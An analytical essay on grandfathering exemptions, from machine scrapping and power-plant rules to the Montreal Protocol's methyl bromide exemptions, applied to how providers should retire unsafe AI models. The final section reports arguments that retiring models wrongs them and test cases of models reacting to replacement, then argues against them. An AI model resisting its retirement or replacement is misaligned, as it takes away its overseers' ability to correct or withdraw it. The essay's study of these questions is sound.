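A machine earns NR a year before maintenance, and maintaining it at age t costs C(t) a year. In a competitive market, companies scrap it at the age T when maintenance costs as much as the machine earns, so C(T) = NR. A stricter rule for new machines raises their price, M. At a given interest rate, r, companies then buy new machines only if NR rises as well, and a higher NR makes it worthwhile to maintain old machines for longer.

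An invented example, which ignores interest, shows the size of the effect. A machine costs $500 and earns $100 a year. Its annual maintenance cost starts at zero and rises steadily by $10 for each year of age. The machine breaks even over its life, and the company scraps it after 10 years. If a rule adds $105 to the price of new machines, they must earn $110 a year to break even, and companies keep their machines for 11 years.

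If the old machines are dirtier, pollution can rise for a while. Stavins describes an estimate of this effect for the 1981 American car emission standards. The standards made new cars more expensive, so sales of new cars fell by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than without the standards, but by 1990 they were 4.5 percent lower.

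Power stations last longer than cars, so the effect can persist. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) studied an American rule that required costly sulphur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones. The exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a fall from 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those chances stayed constant, a boiler's average remaining life would rise from 25 years to more than 60. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, and the extra pollution caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

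Other work on the same programme is less critical. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that owners invested less in old plants for fear of losing their exemption, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, doubts that regulating existing power stations from the start would have worked. To judge an exemption fairly, we need to compare it with a rule that legislators could have passed and enforced.

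Economics also offers a respectable case for exempting some existing users from a new rule. Shavell (2007), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, argues that people who complied with the old rule must pay to adjust to the new one, and that the extra benefit of making them do so may be small. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argue that exemptions without real limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them. The problem gets worse if owners can modernise old equipment and still keep the exemption. These arguments are compatible, because a regulator can grant an exemption for Shavell's reason and still limit it as Nash and Revesz suggest.

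Stavins expects such rules to do the most harm when equipment lasts a long time, new equipment is much cleaner, and old equipment gets dirtier with age. Aircraft certainly last a long time. Hosted AI models don't, because providers retire them quickly, but newer models may be much safer and old ones may become easier to misuse as jailbreaks spread. The danger is greater for open-weight models and for products that regulators exempt as long as nobody changes them. If a hospital must spend nine months checking a new model but can keep the old one without checks, it will tend to keep the old one. Requiring regular safety checks for both would weaken that incentive.

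### Exemptions that shrank and one that did not

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, provides evidence on how to design an exemption. It strictly limited one exemption for methyl bromide and left another open-ended. Growers use this gas to kill pests in soil before planting, and companies use it to treat stored goods and buildings. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it by the start of 2005, and developing countries by the start of 2015, except for uses that qualified as "critical". The treaty also allowed "essential uses" of other chemicals, such as the propellants in asthma inhalers.

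The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) sets out the test for a critical use:

- Losing methyl bromide for this use would significantly disrupt a market.
- The user has no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and local circumstances.
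- The user has taken all feasible steps to reduce both the use and the emissions.
- Existing stocks cannot meet the need.
- The country is making an appropriate effort to find alternatives and get them approved. A developed country must have a research programme.

A country applies for a stated number of tonnes for a particular use and year. Experts can recommend all of it, part of it or none, and the treaty's members then decide. The decision that set the reporting rules describes exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations." One weakness is that the country seeking the exemption, rather than the experts, decides whether the market disruption would be significant.

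Countries submitted more than 140 requests for 2005, totalling 18,700 tonnes, but only one for 2025, for 2.85 tonnes. Members did not always approve the full amount, and for 2008 they allowed 6,990 of the 8,298 tonnes requested. Requests rose from 484 tonnes for 2014 to 917 tonnes for 2015, when the deadline for developing countries arrived, then fell again.

Requests probably fell faster than use, because some growers could draw on old stocks. Most countries do not have to report these stocks. The panel thinks they may total about 1,000 tonnes, but that is a small fraction of what countries requested for 2005 alone.

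The final request came from Canada, for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island. Canada had asked for 5.261 tonnes for this nursery for 2011 and still wanted 5.017 tonnes for 2023, so the worldwide total fell mainly because other users left. Yearly reviews kept the nursery's exemption small but did not end its dependence, although it was researching ways to grow plants without soil and testing another fumigant.

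By contrast, the treaty does not limit the methyl bromide that countries use for quarantine, which means treating goods against pests before they cross a border, so nobody has to apply for it each year. This use stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year for more than two decades, according to the Ozone Secretariat (2024), which administers the treaty. Alternatives could replace 30 to 40 percent of it.

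This is partly because trade grew. NAPPO, North America's plant-protection organisation, notes that the amount of methyl bromide used per unit of trade may have fallen. Quarantine also protects farms and forests from new pests. Some treatment rules specify only methyl bromide, so an exporter may be unable to switch even if another treatment works. Many aircraft owners face the same problem because of their certificates, as do institutions that have approved only one AI model.

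Quarantine differs from growing strawberries, so the contrast does not prove that yearly applications caused the fall in critical uses. But it is hard to believe that countries would have kept using thousands of tonnes of replaceable methyl bromide for quarantine if they had needed to justify each tonne. An AI provider should likewise make exempt users reapply, for a stated amount of use, instead of waiting for them to leave.

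### A worked example

Suppose one month of use of an unsafe model by all its users counts as one unit, and harm rises in proportion to use. The provider can give everyone 18 months to switch, or it can set a six-month deadline and give 12 more months to users who cannot switch by then.

| Plan | Calculation | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months for everyone | 18 × 1 | 18 units |
| 6 months for everyone, then 12 more for users with 10% of the use | 6 + (12 × 0.1) | 7.2 units |
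| 6 months for everyone, then 12 more for users with 70% of the use | 6 + (12 × 0.7) | 14.4 units |

The exemption plan avoids 10.8 units if the exempt group accounts for 10 percent of use, but only 3.6 if it accounts for 70 percent, the share of avgas that trade groups usually attribute to aircraft that need high-octane fuel. The calculation does not use the number of exempt customers.

Safeguards can partly make up for a large exempt group. If they halve the harm from each use during the extra 12 months, the 70 percent group's use in that period causes as much harm as 4.2 units of ordinary use, and the total falls from 14.4 units to the equivalent of 10.2. The provider could also shorten the same group's exemption to four extra months, which would bring the total to 8.8 units without new safeguards.

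The example assumes that people use the model at the full rate until their own deadline. This is pessimistic, but probably only slightly, because many developers switch late. The example also leaves out what users lose by switching. If that loss would outweigh the harm avoided, a longer deadline is better overall, though perhaps not for the people the model harms.

Suppose the danger is so severe that the provider will accept no more than half a unit of harm in total. Full use would reach that limit in about 15 days, which rules out a six-month deadline. Even if everyone else stopped at once, an exempt group with 10 percent of the use would reach the limit after five months, and one with 70 percent after about three weeks. Safeguards that removed 90 percent of the harm would extend these periods to 50 months and about seven months, long enough to give the 10 percent group its extra year but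 not the 70 percent group.

For some faults, the harm from an exemption may depend more on who the exempt users are than on how much they use the model. If the danger is that criminals can get help with a weapon, a hospital that uses the model to summarise records adds little to that danger, provided that nobody else can get into its account. If the model flatters people into delusions, the users most attached to it may be those it endangers most, and exempting them would keep exposing them to that danger. If an agent breaks into outside systems on its own initiative, restricting it to trustworthy customers does not make it safe unless its access is also tightly limited.

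### Deciding on an exemption

The provider or regulator should ask users who say they cannot switch to prove it. Good evidence would be results from testing the recommended replacement and at least one competitor on the user's own tasks, or a dated application to the body that must approve the change. *Regulation Works* describes how carmakers called each new safety requirement premature, and how industries later found that compliance cost less than they had predicted. Users who predict disaster may be right, but they should have to show test results. If the only obstacle is an approval, the approving body may be able to speed it up.

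Who pays for the transition affects how hard providers and users work to complete it. A surcharge like the one on Amazon's older models gives exempt users a reason to switch sooner, but a provider should not profit from its own faulty product. It would be reasonable for the provider to pay for safeguards and basic help with switching. Exempt users who can afford it would pay a fee that rises every few months, and the money would help those who cannot. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that helps developing countries adopt alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals. A government that relies on small clinics or village airlines may have to pay for their transition itself.

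Extra time should come with safeguards that the provider has tested against the model's specific fault. If a model gives unreliable medical advice, for example, a hospital could keep using it to sort letters but not to answer patients. If no safeguard reduces the harm, the provider should shorten or refuse the exemption. Exempt users should report incidents, and the provider should be able to suspend access for all of them on the same day.

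Each exemption needs an end date on which access stops unless the user has made a new case. Each renewal should normally allow less use than before. Without that requirement, an exemption can settle at a steady level, as Canada's did for twelve years.

A ban on new users should also cover new uses by existing customers. Otherwise a company could get an exemption for one old program and then build five more on the same model, each of which would later need time to move to another model.

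When only a few users remain, solving their problems individually may be cheaper than keeping the model running. The provider could send engineers to rewrite a clinic's prompts, share its test results with the clinic's regulator, or pay for staff to do the model's work by hand for a few months. Doing this for every customer at the start would have been impractical.

People who are emotionally attached to a model do not fit this process well. They have no test results to submit, and if the model is unsafe because it encourages unhealthy dependence, a long exemption prolongs the harm. Gradually reducing their access, as Character.AI did, and offering human support would suit them better than making them apply for an exemption. Adults whose attachment endangers nobody, including themselves, have a stronger claim to keep the model, though in that case the model is not unsafe for that use.

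### Do the model's own interests count?

The discussion so far has covered only people's interests, but retirement may also affect the models' own. In *On Deprecations*, Tessera and Janus (2025) argue that retiring language models is wrong because it is wholly or partly irreversible and nobody knows enough to justify it. They are uncertain whether models have moral status and whether retirement harms them. They also think that cooperating with models may be a more robust route to safety than controlling them, and that retirements threaten that cooperation. Anthropic takes part of this worry seriously because of how some of its models behaved in tests when they faced replacement.

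*Future agents shouldn't care about being undeployed for misbehavior* replies that AI companies already stop using nearly all the intermediate versions from training, even sooner than they retire public models. It also argues that, as long as the company keeps its weights, a model with real preferences about the world should care far more about whether humanity avoids building a hostile superintelligence than about its own time in service. This argument may not persuade someone who thinks a model's interest lies in running now, and nobody yet knows whether current models have interests at all.

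Storing the weights answers much of the objection, because the provider can then reverse the retirement. The provider also has better ways to respect any interests an unsafe model might have that don't expose the public to it, such as recording its preferences and letting researchers run it under supervision. A hospital suspends a surgeon who endangers patients, even though the surgeon undoubtedly has interests and may lose a career. A model whose interests are much less certain should not have a stronger right to stay in service.
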